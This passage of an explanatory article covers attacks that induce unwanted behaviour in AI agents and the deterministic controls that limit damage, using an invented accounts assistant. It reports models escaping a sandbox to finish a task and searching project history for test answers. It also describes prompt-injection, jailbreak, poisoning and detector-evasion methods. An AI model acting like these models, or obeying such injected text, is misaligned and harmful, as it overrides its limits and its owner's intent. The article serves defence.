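# Unwanted AI model behaviour as the goal of attacks, and the controls that limit its effects

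## How attacks work by changing what a model does

A machine-learning model is a program that uses numerical parameters to turn an input into an output. Engineers set those parameters by training the model on example data instead of writing rules by hand. A spam filter is one such model, and so is a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. On its own, a language model can only respond with text, but engineers can make it part of an agent by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary software that can send a message, read a record or run a program. The model then produces tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that specify a tool and the values to use. The surrounding software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which produces the next call or a final answer.

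An agent, then, is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, step by step. Some definitions ask for more. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires that the system keep state between turns and plan towards a goal. In the OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* agency is a matter of degree, from a camera that opens a door to agents that plan and act in a loop with no human involved. (The Exchange is an open guide to AI security, which more than 170 specialists write under the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, a non-profit foundation.)

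In this invented example, a mid-sized company owns an accounts assistant, an agent built on a language model. Its user is a clerk in the finance office. The assistant reads her incoming email and can look up any of 10,000 customer records, send email in her name and schedule payments to suppliers. Several parties can influence what the model does: the supplier that trained it, the company that wrote its standing instructions, the clerk who types requests, and anyone who knows her email address.

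Unwanted model behaviour is any output or action of a model that its owner did not intend. Many attacks on AI systems aim to produce it, and they differ mainly in which input the attacker controls and when the attacker controls it.

### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

In an evasion attack the attacker controls the data that a finished model receives at the moment of use. On the definition in the OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats*, the attacker crafts that data so that a model which performs correctly on normal input makes a wrong decision. A famous laboratory case is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. It starts from J(θ, x, l), a measure of how wrong the model's answer is for an image x with correct label l, given the parameters θ. The attacker computes how J changes with each pixel, keeps only the direction of that change and multiplies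 it by a small number ε:

p = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, l))

Adding p to the image shifts each pixel by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction increases the error. The picture looks the same to a person, but the model may now label a panda a gibbon. An attacker must have the model's parameters to use this method. An attacker without them can look for a working input by trial and error, which is likely to take thousands of queries according to the OWASP AI Exchange, or can prepare the input on a similar model and then send the finished version to the target. If a classifier screened invoices before they reached the accounts assistant, a fraudster might reword his invoice until the classifier scored it as routine.

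In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the model's training data or the model itself, and the effect appears later, when somebody uses the model. The OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* describes how an attacker can tamper with training data, alter parameters or code in the developer's environment, or supply a ready-made model that has already been manipulated. Sabotage makes the model fail on ordinary inputs, so testers tend to notice it. A backdoor makes the model fail only on an input that the attacker chose in advance. For instance, a fraud detector might pass a fraudulent payment because it is for one particular amount. Testers are unlikely to find a backdoor because they mostly try normal cases and cannot detect it by reading the parameters as they would read code.

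The OWASP AI Exchange's definition of poisoning also includes manipulating reference data that a system inserts into a model's input. Agents with long-term memory are vulnerable to this kind of poisoning. Chu cites MINJA, a 2025 experiment in which attackers who could only send queries planted entries in an agent's memory with a 98.2% success rate. That figure doesn't measure how often the planted entries led to harmful actions.

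Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. Like evasion, it happens while the model is in use, but the attacker supplies instructions rather than misleading data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. The attacker may tell the model to ignore its earlier orders, ask it to play a character with no rules, or spread a forbidden request over several harmless-looking messages. The OWASP AI Exchange cites two cases: in 2023, users of a Chevrolet chatbot obtained statements that could bind the company, and in 2024, the parcel firm DPD's chatbot produced offensive language. In a plain chatbot, the person who writes the injection is usually also the one who receives the output, which limits the damage.

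In the indirect form, a third party writes the text and the application itself puts it into the prompt. For example, a job applicant can hide an instruction in his application, in white letters on a white page, telling the model to invite him to an interview. The OWASP AI Exchange refers to a talk by the security researcher Johann Rehberger for a case in which the model could read websites and had access to a user's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. Instructions hidden on a website could lead the model to make a private project public. Such attacks are possible because the owner's instructions and the stranger's text reach the model through the same channel, and most current models have no strict mechanism for ignoring a marked part of the input. The accounts assistant is badly exposed because its job is to read what strangers send.

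### What the attacker gains from the behaviour

Except for the occasional prankster, attackers gain little from an odd output alone. Suppose an invoice contains hidden text that makes the model produce an instruction to pay €48,000 to a new account today. In a program that only summarises mail, the clerk sees a strange sentence in her summary and might ring the supplier. In an accounts assistant, the model issues the instruction as a tool call, and the payment software carries it out. The attacker's work and the model's failure are the same in both cases, but the size of the loss depends on what the company has connected to the model.

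Chu observes that agents can cause harm through a combination of actions that the system permits individually. For example, the accounts assistant is allowed to look up customers and to send mail, so an attacker who can steer it could have it send them the customer list.

Other attacks can succeed while the model behaves exactly as its owner intended. To copy a model, an attacker sends it many inputs, collects the answers, which may all be correct, and trains a new model on the pairs. The owner loses the commercial value of the model, and the attacker can practise evasion on the copy unobserved. Attackers who want the training data can use membership inference: they submit a person's details and judge from the model's confidence whether that person was in the training set. Resource exhaustion attacks aim to use up the owner's computing capacity or budget. According to Infosecurity Magazine's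 *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, a report on OWASP's August 2026 list of top ten risks, uncontrolled use of a model can interrupt a service, run up unsustainable costs or help an attacker to clone the model.

Attacks that change what a model does overlap with attacks that take information from it. A model that recites personal data from its training set does something its owner did not intend, and an injected instruction can extract secrets as well as deceive. The distinction still matters in practice, because restricting an assistant's power to make payments does not stop a competitor from copying the model by collecting its correct answers.

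### Causes without an attacker, and two errors of trust

Section 1.3 of the OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls* starts from the same observation, that unwanted behaviour is the intended result of many attacks, and then adds causes that don't involve an attacker. Training data may be insufficient or wrong, a model may become outdated as the world changes, and engineers may make mistakes with data and models. Model output may also end up in the training data of later models, a feedback loop that leads to what researchers call model collapse. If the accounts assistant reads the "125,00" on a Dutch invoice as 12,500 and pays that amount, the company loses money even though nobody attacked it. For this reason, the OWASP AI Exchange treats control of unwanted behaviour as a responsibility the security team shares with others.

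It also warns of two ways of trusting a model too much. Overreliance means that users believe the model's output too readily, and excessive agency means that engineers give the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than they should. Overreliance can lead to the same loss as excessive agency, even if the program has no tools. For example, a clerk who has stopped questioning her mail summaries may read the strange sentence about a new account and make the payment herself. An engineer gives an assistant excessive agency by opening all 10,000 customer records to it when its daily work involves only a few dozen. Both errors are more likely because language models tend to sound confident whether or not their output is true.

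Practitioners have grown more worried about excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgment and incident records agree most clearly. Zenity sponsors the project, so he is not a disinterested source.

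### A faithful model and a harmful instruction

Suppose the clerk finds a long month-end checklist on a bookkeepers' forum and pastes it into the assistant without reading it. One step far down is to send the customer list to an outside address. If the model follows every step exactly, has it misbehaved?

The action counts as unwanted behaviour even though the model did what the clerk asked, because unwanted behaviour is defined by what the owner intended, and the company never intended to give its customer list away. OWASP's account of prompt injection, as Infosecurity Magazine summarises it, tends to support this view, since it includes input from a legitimate user if that input alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. There is a case that the action should not count and that the fault is the clerk's, because the assistant exists to carry out her requests, this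 one came through the proper channel, and a model that refused her instructions would be a worse tool.

A drawback of this reading is its breadth, since it also covers a clerk who deliberately tells the assistant to pay her own account. The tool call may be identical in cases of fraud, carelessness and outside attack, so telling them apart requires investigating the people involved. The example also shows that marking strangers' text as untrusted before the model reads it does not help when the user has pasted that text into her own request. A cap on how many records may leave the company works regardless of who wrote the instruction.

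### The confused deputy

A version of this puzzle arose in computer security long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about language use in a file in a system directory, SYSX, so staff gave it a licence to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered SYSX, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

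Hardy looked for the faulty line of code and could not find one. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to name such files. It also could not refuse everything in SYSX, because someone with proper access might want output there. Banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user's authority to write the debugging file and its own licence to write the statistics, and could not state which one it was using.

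Tymshare's programmers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. A user without access to the billing file would have had no such reference to pass on.

A confused deputy is a program that someone steers into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. The accounts assistant under indirect prompt injection fits this description. The stranger who sends the mail cannot schedule a payment, but the assistant can, and the payment software receives only the assistant's valid credentials. The assistant is harder to protect than the Tymshare compiler in one respect. The attacker could influence the compiler only through the file name, a single known field, whereas any sentence in a mail might change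 which tool the model calls and with what values. The pasted checklist fits the description less well, because the clerk may well have had the right to send the customer list herself.

### One attack from arrival to discovery

Prevention covers controls that make an attack less likely to change the model's behaviour. Detection covers controls that reveal an attack or its results. Containment means keeping the effects of unwanted behaviour within a chosen limit, whatever caused the behaviour, and any measure that helps do this is an impact-limiting control. In an attack on the accounts assistant, the three apply at different times.

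| Moment | Event | A control that could act |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | A mail arrives with an invoice and a hidden instruction | Prevention: software removes invisible text |
| 09:01 | The model reads the mail and adopts the instruction | Prevention: earlier training makes this less likely |
| 09:02 | The model requests all 10,000 customer records | Containment: the lookup tool releases only the sender's own record |
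| 09:03 | The model schedules €48,000 to a new account for Friday | Containment: the payment software caps payments to new accounts at €500 |
| Wednesday | The clerk notices an account she does not know | Detection; she can still cancel the payment |

Prevention can work only until the model adopts the attacker's instruction. Detection can happen at any point, from a filter flagging the email on arrival to an auditor finding the loss a year later, but it reduces the damage only if somebody can still act on it. Containment limits the harm after the model has gone wrong, though engineers must build it before the attack. The measure of containment is the blast radius, the most harm the system could do if its model behaved as badly as possible. Without limits, that includes every customer record and any money the assistant can reach.

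Writers use the term "prevention" differently, even within one guide. The OWASP AI Exchange classes the isolation of agents in restricted environments as prevention, and describes limits on a model's permissions as preventative because they stop a harmful action before it happens. Relative to the model's behaviour, both are containment, because they take effect only after that behaviour has changed.

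## Why limiting damage is treated as a separate layer

Limiting damage is treated as a separate layer because some attacks get past prevention, and detection misses some of these or notices them too late. Attacks, errors and changes in the data can also lead to the same harmful action, so one limit on that action can protect against all three. Ordinary software can enforce this limit without relying on the model's judgement.

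*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as companies give more capable agents more access.

### Prevention leaves some attacks successful

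In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden material out of a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested the defences against fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks that took no account of the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

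The researchers' attacks share one loop. The attacker proposes several texts, runs them against the defended model, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best to write the next batch. In one version, a language model wrote the texts and the researchers retrained it on the scores. In another, a genetic algorithm kept the most successful texts while a language model varied them. A third used the model's internal values to calculate which words to change, although the researchers consider this method unreliable. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded on every test.

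Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, which is any text, file or data that someone the system does not trust could have written. On AgentDojo, a public collection of tasks for testing agents, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains the model on examples of injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive search 96%. One text that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious steps as a check the assistant had to complete before carrying out the user's request. Repeating the request did not help, because the injected steps now appeared to be part of it.

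The researchers broke twelve defences, but that doesn't prove an ordinary fraudster could. They assumed the attacker had a large computing budget and, in some tests, could see a detector's confidence scores. They were testing whether an attacker could break each defence at all, regardless of the effort required. A fraudster who writes to a finance office can't see the model or its intermediate output, and may get only a few tries.

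Developers report much lower figures for recent models. Anthropic reports that on Agent Red Teaming, a set of tests from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic has since retired that test because its models scored too near the top to be distinguished. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report released with the model in July 2026, uses a successor with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic found that attackers succeeded against the model 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. They succeeded far more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0% within 15 attempts.

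Such percentages also depend on whether the tester counts attempts or scenarios. In a coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. An extra safeguard that inspects the text returned by tools lowered these figures to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios. Anthropic considers its adaptive tests easier for attackers than real conditions, because real attackers usually do not know the set-up they are facing and repeated attempts may expose them. However, the attack tool in the coding test was trained on earlier models, and one trained on Opus 5 might do better.

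Gaps remain against poisoning and evasion as well. Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A developer therefore cannot rely on the volume of training text to prevent poisoning. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and one that triggers a particular payment may be harder to plant. Nasr and colleagues point out that evasion attacks using variants of simple, known methods have regularly broken defences published at leading conferences. Engineers can make a classifier meaningfully more robust by generating new attacks throughout training, but only against the kinds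 of attack they generate.

### Why the gap may be permanent

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a reason to expect that prompt injection will never go away entirely. It compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

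David C argues that developers cannot apply such a remedy to language models. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it, and at that level there is no difference between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, or mark which passages are data, but neither measure changes how the underlying technology works. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, such as the compiler in Hardy's story, but he thinks that with a language model they can only make a successful attack less likely and limit the damage it causes. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model.

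The argument gives a reason why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore injected text, but it doesn't show how often the model will follow it. People have no separate channel for instructions either, yet a well-trained bank clerk seldom obeys a stranger's letter. David C writes only that injection may never have a full remedy. That is enough to support the first premise, provided that the failure rate stays above zero and attackers can send as many emails as they like.

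### Detection misses attacks or comes too late

Some detectors label text as safe or unsafe before the model acts on it. Nasr and colleagues attacked four of these with an adaptive search, which got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts resembled routine office messages. In one, a new company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain temporary file. A detector strict enough to block that sentence would also block many legitimate emails. Combining detectors did not solve the problem, though the researchers still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

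A cleverer detector, MELON, runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the material the tools returned. It raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call in both runs, because the call then probably came from the material rather than the user. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of how it works. An attacker who had read the MELON paper reached 95% by adding a line that told automated systems to disregard the instructions if they were only summarising, so that the malicious call appeared only in the first run.

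Malicious instructions can also reach an agent through its own user, a route that a detector has no grounds to flag. In February 2026 Anthropic held an internal red-team exercise, a test in which people attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. A researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, along with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Most of the prompt was routine set-up, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. In 25 runs of the same prompt, the agent sent the credentials out 24 times.

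Anthropic's safeguards inside the model work largely by comparing an action with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The clerk who pastes a checklist from a forum into the accounts assistant is in the same situation. The figure of 24 in 25 measures how reliably one prompt worked once somebody had run it, not how often employees would fall for such an email.

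Some warnings come only after the damage is done. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an agent that read its owner's mail, ran hidden code and only then warned him. The supplier has since fixed the problem. Logs may not reveal an attack either. Anthropic notes that when poisoned text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows a successful, authorised request.

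How soon an attack must be detected to prevent damage depends on the action. The clerk can cancel a fraudulent payment until the day it is due, but nobody can retrieve a customer list that the assistant has mailed out. The same detector might therefore protect the company's money fairly well but do very little to protect its customers.

The best argument for detection is that attackers seldom succeed at once. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine his attack, and each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice him. This works against someone who practises on the live target, but a patient attacker may build a similar assistant, practise on it in private and send the company only the emails that worked.

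### One bound for attack, error and drift

Anthropic attributes harmful actions to misuse by the user (including carelessness), misbehaviour by the model or attacks from outside. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, to finish a task they had been given. One model searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic adds that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, so misbehaviour may not become less common as models improve. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* also warns that an agent working on a long problem may attempt an unsafe shortcut that no attacker prompted.

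*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of different failures that lead to similar harm. One agent runs code that an attacker injected. Another misreads an instruction and deletes files still in use because their names contain the word "old". A third gets caught in a loop and makes 10,000 unintended requests. These are illustrations rather than measured incidents, but they show that the final action may reveal little about its cause.

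Suppose the accounts assistant requests a payment of €48,000 to an account the company has never used. The cause could be a fraudster's email, a misread decimal comma or a supplier's new invoice layout. An injection detector would help only with the email, and better training on number formats would help only with the comma. A test with recent invoices might reveal the layout problem. The €500 cap on payments to new accounts blocks the payment in all three cases, and its programmer did not have to foresee any of them. Anthropic makes the same point about credentials. If they never enter the agent's environment, the agent cannot leak them, whatever the cause.

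One bound doesn't cover every harm. The €500 cap doesn't help if the new layout leads the assistant to pay a familiar supplier ten times over. An egress control, which limits where a system may send data, stops data theft but doesn't keep an agent from deleting the wrong files. Attackers make these gaps more dangerous because they look for them, while errors fall more or less anywhere. The company needs a bound for each kind of harmful action, but not a separate one for each cause.

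This saves a lot of work when a system has few powers. The accounts assistant has only four, and an engineer can review the worst use of each in an afternoon, whereas nobody can review every text that might cause those uses because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways. The premise is weaker for an agent that may run any program, since the list of harmful actions is then also very long.

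### A rule that does not rely on the model's judgement

The payment cap is a deterministic control, a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model and applies in the same way whatever the model's output contains. When the assistant requests a payment, the software reads the amount, looks up whether the account is new and compares the amount with 500. Hidden text in an invoice can change the amount or the account number in the request, but not the comparison, because the software never reads the invoice. Training and detectors are probabilistic controls, which work most of the time, but an attacker's text reaches them directly and may alter their result.

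Anthropic concluded that only controls outside the model would have worked in its February exercise. An egress control would have blocked the transmission regardless of who asked for it, and a limit on which files the agent could open would have kept it from reading the credentials. David C advises developers to concentrate on such safeguards instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Google uses fixed rules outside its Gemini model to restrict which web addresses the agent may open or send information to, because no detector catches every injection.

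Such rules cannot detect an action's purpose. Section 1.3 of the OWASP AI Exchange's guide says that checks on tool calls do not catch a request that has the correct form but the wrong intention, and do not prevent misuse of a tool that the agent has permission to use. A €450 payment satisfies the cap whether it is legitimate or goes to a fraudster, and the software cannot tell the difference. The guide notes that engineers often cannot specify wanted and unwanted behaviour completely. Engineers may also write a rule badly. The fourth premise therefore supports a limit on the loss per action, but does not show that actions below the limit are harmless.

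### The arithmetic of a cap

A small calculation shows how the premises combine. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose the accounts assistant receives N = 1,000 hostile mails a year, a share p = 1% gets past prevention, and the company catches a share d = 80% of those in time. Each remaining success exposes L customer records. Then

expected successes = N · p · (1 − d) = 1,000 · 0.01 · 0.2 = 2

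expected exposure = N · p · (1 − d) · L

Without a limit, L is 10,000 and the expected exposure is 20,000 records a year. This is more records than the company has because a second theft exposes the same customers again. The 1% is a reasonable assumption. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker, in tests of an Anthropic system, as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

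If every mail has the same chance of success, 0.2%, and the mails succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in the year is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86.5%

The company can now spend its money on halving the successes, or on a cap that releases at most 50 records per success.

| Measure | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one | Expected exposure in records |
|---|---|---|---|
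| None | 2 | 86.5% | 20,000 |
| Halve the successes | 1 | 63.2% | 10,000 |
| Cap each success at 50 records | 2 | 86.5% | 100 |
| Both | 1 | 63.2% | 50 |

Halving the number of successful attacks would be impressive, but the company would still be more likely than not to suffer a theft. To reduce the expected exposure to 100 records through prevention alone, the security team would have to cut the share of mails that get through from 1% to 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

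The cap does not reduce the number of thefts, so it helps only when harm grows with the number of records stolen. The last column does not show this limitation. If the attacker wants one particular customer's home address, losing 50 records may be as bad as losing 10,000, and only prevention or detection will help.

### What an adaptive attacker does to the calculation

The 86.5% chance of at least one success assumes that the mails succeed or fail independently of each other. The expected number of successes, 0.2% of 1,000, is 2 even without that assumption. Suppose all 1,000 mails contain the same text, which has a 0.2% chance of working every time and otherwise never works. The expected number is still 2, but the company has a 99.8% chance of no thefts that year and a 0.2% chance of 1,000.

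Real attacks lie in between. In the coding test of Opus 5, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and broke 13 of them. If each attempt had had an independent 0.56% chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 27. Successes clustered in the weaker scenarios. An owner who multiplies a supplier's published rate by the number of hostile emails may therefore overestimate the chance of at least one theft and underestimate how many more will follow the first.

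Multiplying p by (1 − d) also assumes that the mails that get past prevention are no harder to detect than the rest. They may well be harder, since a mail that reads like office routine can get past both prevention and detection. If the company catches only 20% of the mails that got through, the expected successes rise from 2 to 8, which would expose 80,000 records without the cap and 400 with it.

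An adaptive attacker raises the rates at which prevention and detection fail, because he reuses what works. Suppose he finds a text that defeats both half the time and uses it in 100 of the year's mails. The company can then expect about 52 thefts. With a cap of 50 records per theft, these would expose about 2,600 records, compared with about 520,000 without a cap. A limit on the total per day would work better than a cap per theft. Still, the per-theft cap is the only number in the formula that the attacker cannot change by writing a better mail, as long as the software enforces it correctly.

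### Whether better training will make the remainder negligible

Models have quickly become better at resisting attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attackers succeeded against that model 63% of the time within 100 attempts. The corresponding figure for Opus 4.7 was 5–6%, although the tests may not have been identical. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attackers working through a graphical interface broke Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt when the model had no safeguards. In a comparable test five months later, with 200 attempts per scenario, attackers broke Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios.

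The most striking result comes from browsing. Anthropic gave the attacker ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards switched on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents this as a possible end to the largest security problem of AI agents. If the result held everywhere, p would be close to zero and the calculation above would matter much less.

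Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is strong evidence that the success rate is low, but it does not prove that the rate is zero. Even if the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.23%, or 2.3 successes per 1,000 hostile emails, slightly more than in the example. The uncertainty is wider because the attempts were not independent, with ten sharing each scenario. Without the safeguards, attackers succeeded against the same model in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be completely solved.

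More training data does not reliably help either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They had two automated tools attack the same small model, then retrained it separately on each tool's attacks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. At worst, new attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the other. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words.

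They then built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on two small models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their texts over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The experiment is small, and its results may not carry over to the largest models.

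Further progress would weaken the first premise but not the others. A model that never obeyed a stranger could still misread a decimal comma, and it would still carry out a harmful step that its own user had pasted in. Companies are also tempted to give agents more power as models improve, which raises L while p falls. But the objection may hold for an assistant with little access. If the worst it can do is misfile a newsletter, good training is probably enough protection.

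### What bounds cost in usefulness

If the clerk needs statements for 600 customers at the end of the month, a cap of 50 records forces her to ask a colleague with wider access or run the job in twelve parts. The OWASP guide acknowledges that narrow permissions make some tasks fail, frustrate users and create work for administrators. It adds that users have an incentive to leave permissions wide, since narrowing them takes time and a wrong guess stops the work. Anthropic describes the same trade-off in its chat product, which runs code in a temporary environment on the company's servers. This keeps the potential damage very small, but the model cannot access the user's own files.

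Prevention and detection can also obstruct work. Help Net Security reports that in one test PromptGuard, a detector that discards any mail or document it flags, blocked slightly more attacks than the retrained model did. But the agent behind it completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time, because PromptGuard had discarded data the agent needed. A company that rejects caps because they obstruct work should judge its detectors by the same standard.

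Bounds can also make an agent more useful. Anthropic argues that an agent within a tight perimeter can work without a person approving every step, and that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change it. Without adequate bounds, an agent may not be deployed at all. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview from release in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high. The right limits still depend on the task. If the clerk needed 600 records every hour, a cap of 50 would keep the assistant from doing its job, and the company would do better to restrict where the records may go.

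### Whether the layers are really separate

The OWASP AI Exchange proposes a separate layer of controls for limiting the effects of unwanted model behaviour, but its own descriptions of those controls weaken the case for a separate layer. It lists seven controls. It describes least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its present task needs, as preventative, and oversight, by people or by automatic rules, as detection. The other five are model alignment, transparency towards users, repeated testing of the model, explanations of its decisions and tests for bias. A sceptic could fairly conclude that the group is a mixture of prevention and detection under a new name.

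The controls are easier to classify by whether they prevent the manipulation of the model or the harm that follows. Least privilege leaves the model as easy to manipulate as before, so it belongs to containment. Oversight is containment when a reviewer can stop an action in time, for example by refusing a payment before it is sent, and detection when the reviewer only reads about it afterwards. Repeated testing can reveal that a model has drifted or that someone has tampered with it, but it limits harm only if somebody then withdraws or restricts the model.

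Model alignment is the hardest control to assign to one layer. In the guide, it means bringing a model's behaviour into line with human values and intentions, partly through training and partly through standing instructions. Developers can use examples to teach boundaries too complicated for written rules, and the model can apply them to situations nobody listed. This training prevents manipulation when it leads a model to ignore an injected instruction. It might also limit harm when manipulation succeeds. A model that accepts a forged email as genuine could still refuse to send 10,000 customer records to an unknown address because its training has made it cautious with personal data.

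Still, alignment cannot reduce the blast radius, because the blast radius is measured on the assumption that the model's training has failed. The guide reaches a similar conclusion by classing alignment as probabilistic and internal to the model. For high-risk uses, it also requires deterministic controls outside the model.

If the company's risk register lists the accounts assistant's alignment training as both prevention and damage limitation, it counts one protection of the customer records twice. Both entries describe the same training of the same model, so a single well-written email could defeat both. A cap on the number of records the lookup tool returns would add a second protection, because the email never reaches the code that counts the records.

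## Restricting what the model is permitted to do

The most direct way to contain an agent is to apply least privilege, which means withholding every permission its current task does not need. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle for every program and user in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check if somebody misuses a privilege.

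A language model is a confused deputy that is easier to steer than the people and ordinary programs that held privileges in 1975, because an email may be enough to make it misuse a permission. If the company lets the accounts assistant schedule payments, anyone who knows the clerk's address has a small chance of scheduling one too. The company should therefore ask what a hostile stranger could do with the permission. The assistant's good record so far is poor evidence that the permission is safe, because that record depends partly on which emails have arrived.

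The model's job also changes from one request to the next. A compiler always does the same job, so an administrator can work out its permissions once. The accounts assistant may answer a customer in the morning and pay suppliers in the afternoon, so a fixed set of permissions that covers both tasks allows more than either task needs.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not a permission

Suppose the assistant's standing instructions forbid it to pay more than €500 to a new account. The model receives this rule as text, along with the invoices, and the rule only makes such a payment less likely. If the model requests the payment anyway, the payment software carries it out. OWASP advises engineers not to put authorisation rules in a model's instructions, because model errors and injected text can defeat them.

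Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, instructed GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 proposed operations five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of those that disguised a forbidden command. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting that should make a model's answers vary least.

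These figures describe an agent that nobody supervises. Jing counts a request for approval as permission, assuming that the agent would approve its own request. Fewer operations would go through in an office where the clerk answers these requests. An instruction in the prompt is a form of prevention, but it is still worth having because it reduces the number of bad requests that other controls must stop.

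### One payment, step by step

The clerk types "Pay this week's supplier invoices". The model reads an invoice from Brandt Paper, an invented supplier, and produces a tool call to schedule a €1,240 payment to the company for Friday. The model has no connection to the payment system. Its call goes to an enforcement point, which is software that every tool call must pass through.

The enforcement point first checks the form of the call, for instance that the amount field contains a number and the date field contains a date. It then adds facts from sources other than the model: which clerk is logged in, which agent made the call and which task is open. It sends all this to a policy engine, a separate program that holds the rules. The engine checks whether the clerk may schedule such a payment, whether the agent's identity is genuine, whether the task calls for this tool, whether the payee and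 amount are within the limits and whether the task is still open. If every check passes, the enforcement point forwards the call to the payment system. Otherwise it returns a refusal to the model, which can try something else but cannot change the rules.

A short policy for this task might look like this, with illustrative limits:

```
task     pay this week's supplier invoices
user     the clerk who made the request
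agent    accounts-assistant
expires  when the task ends, or after 30 minutes

forbid   schedule_payment   if the account is new
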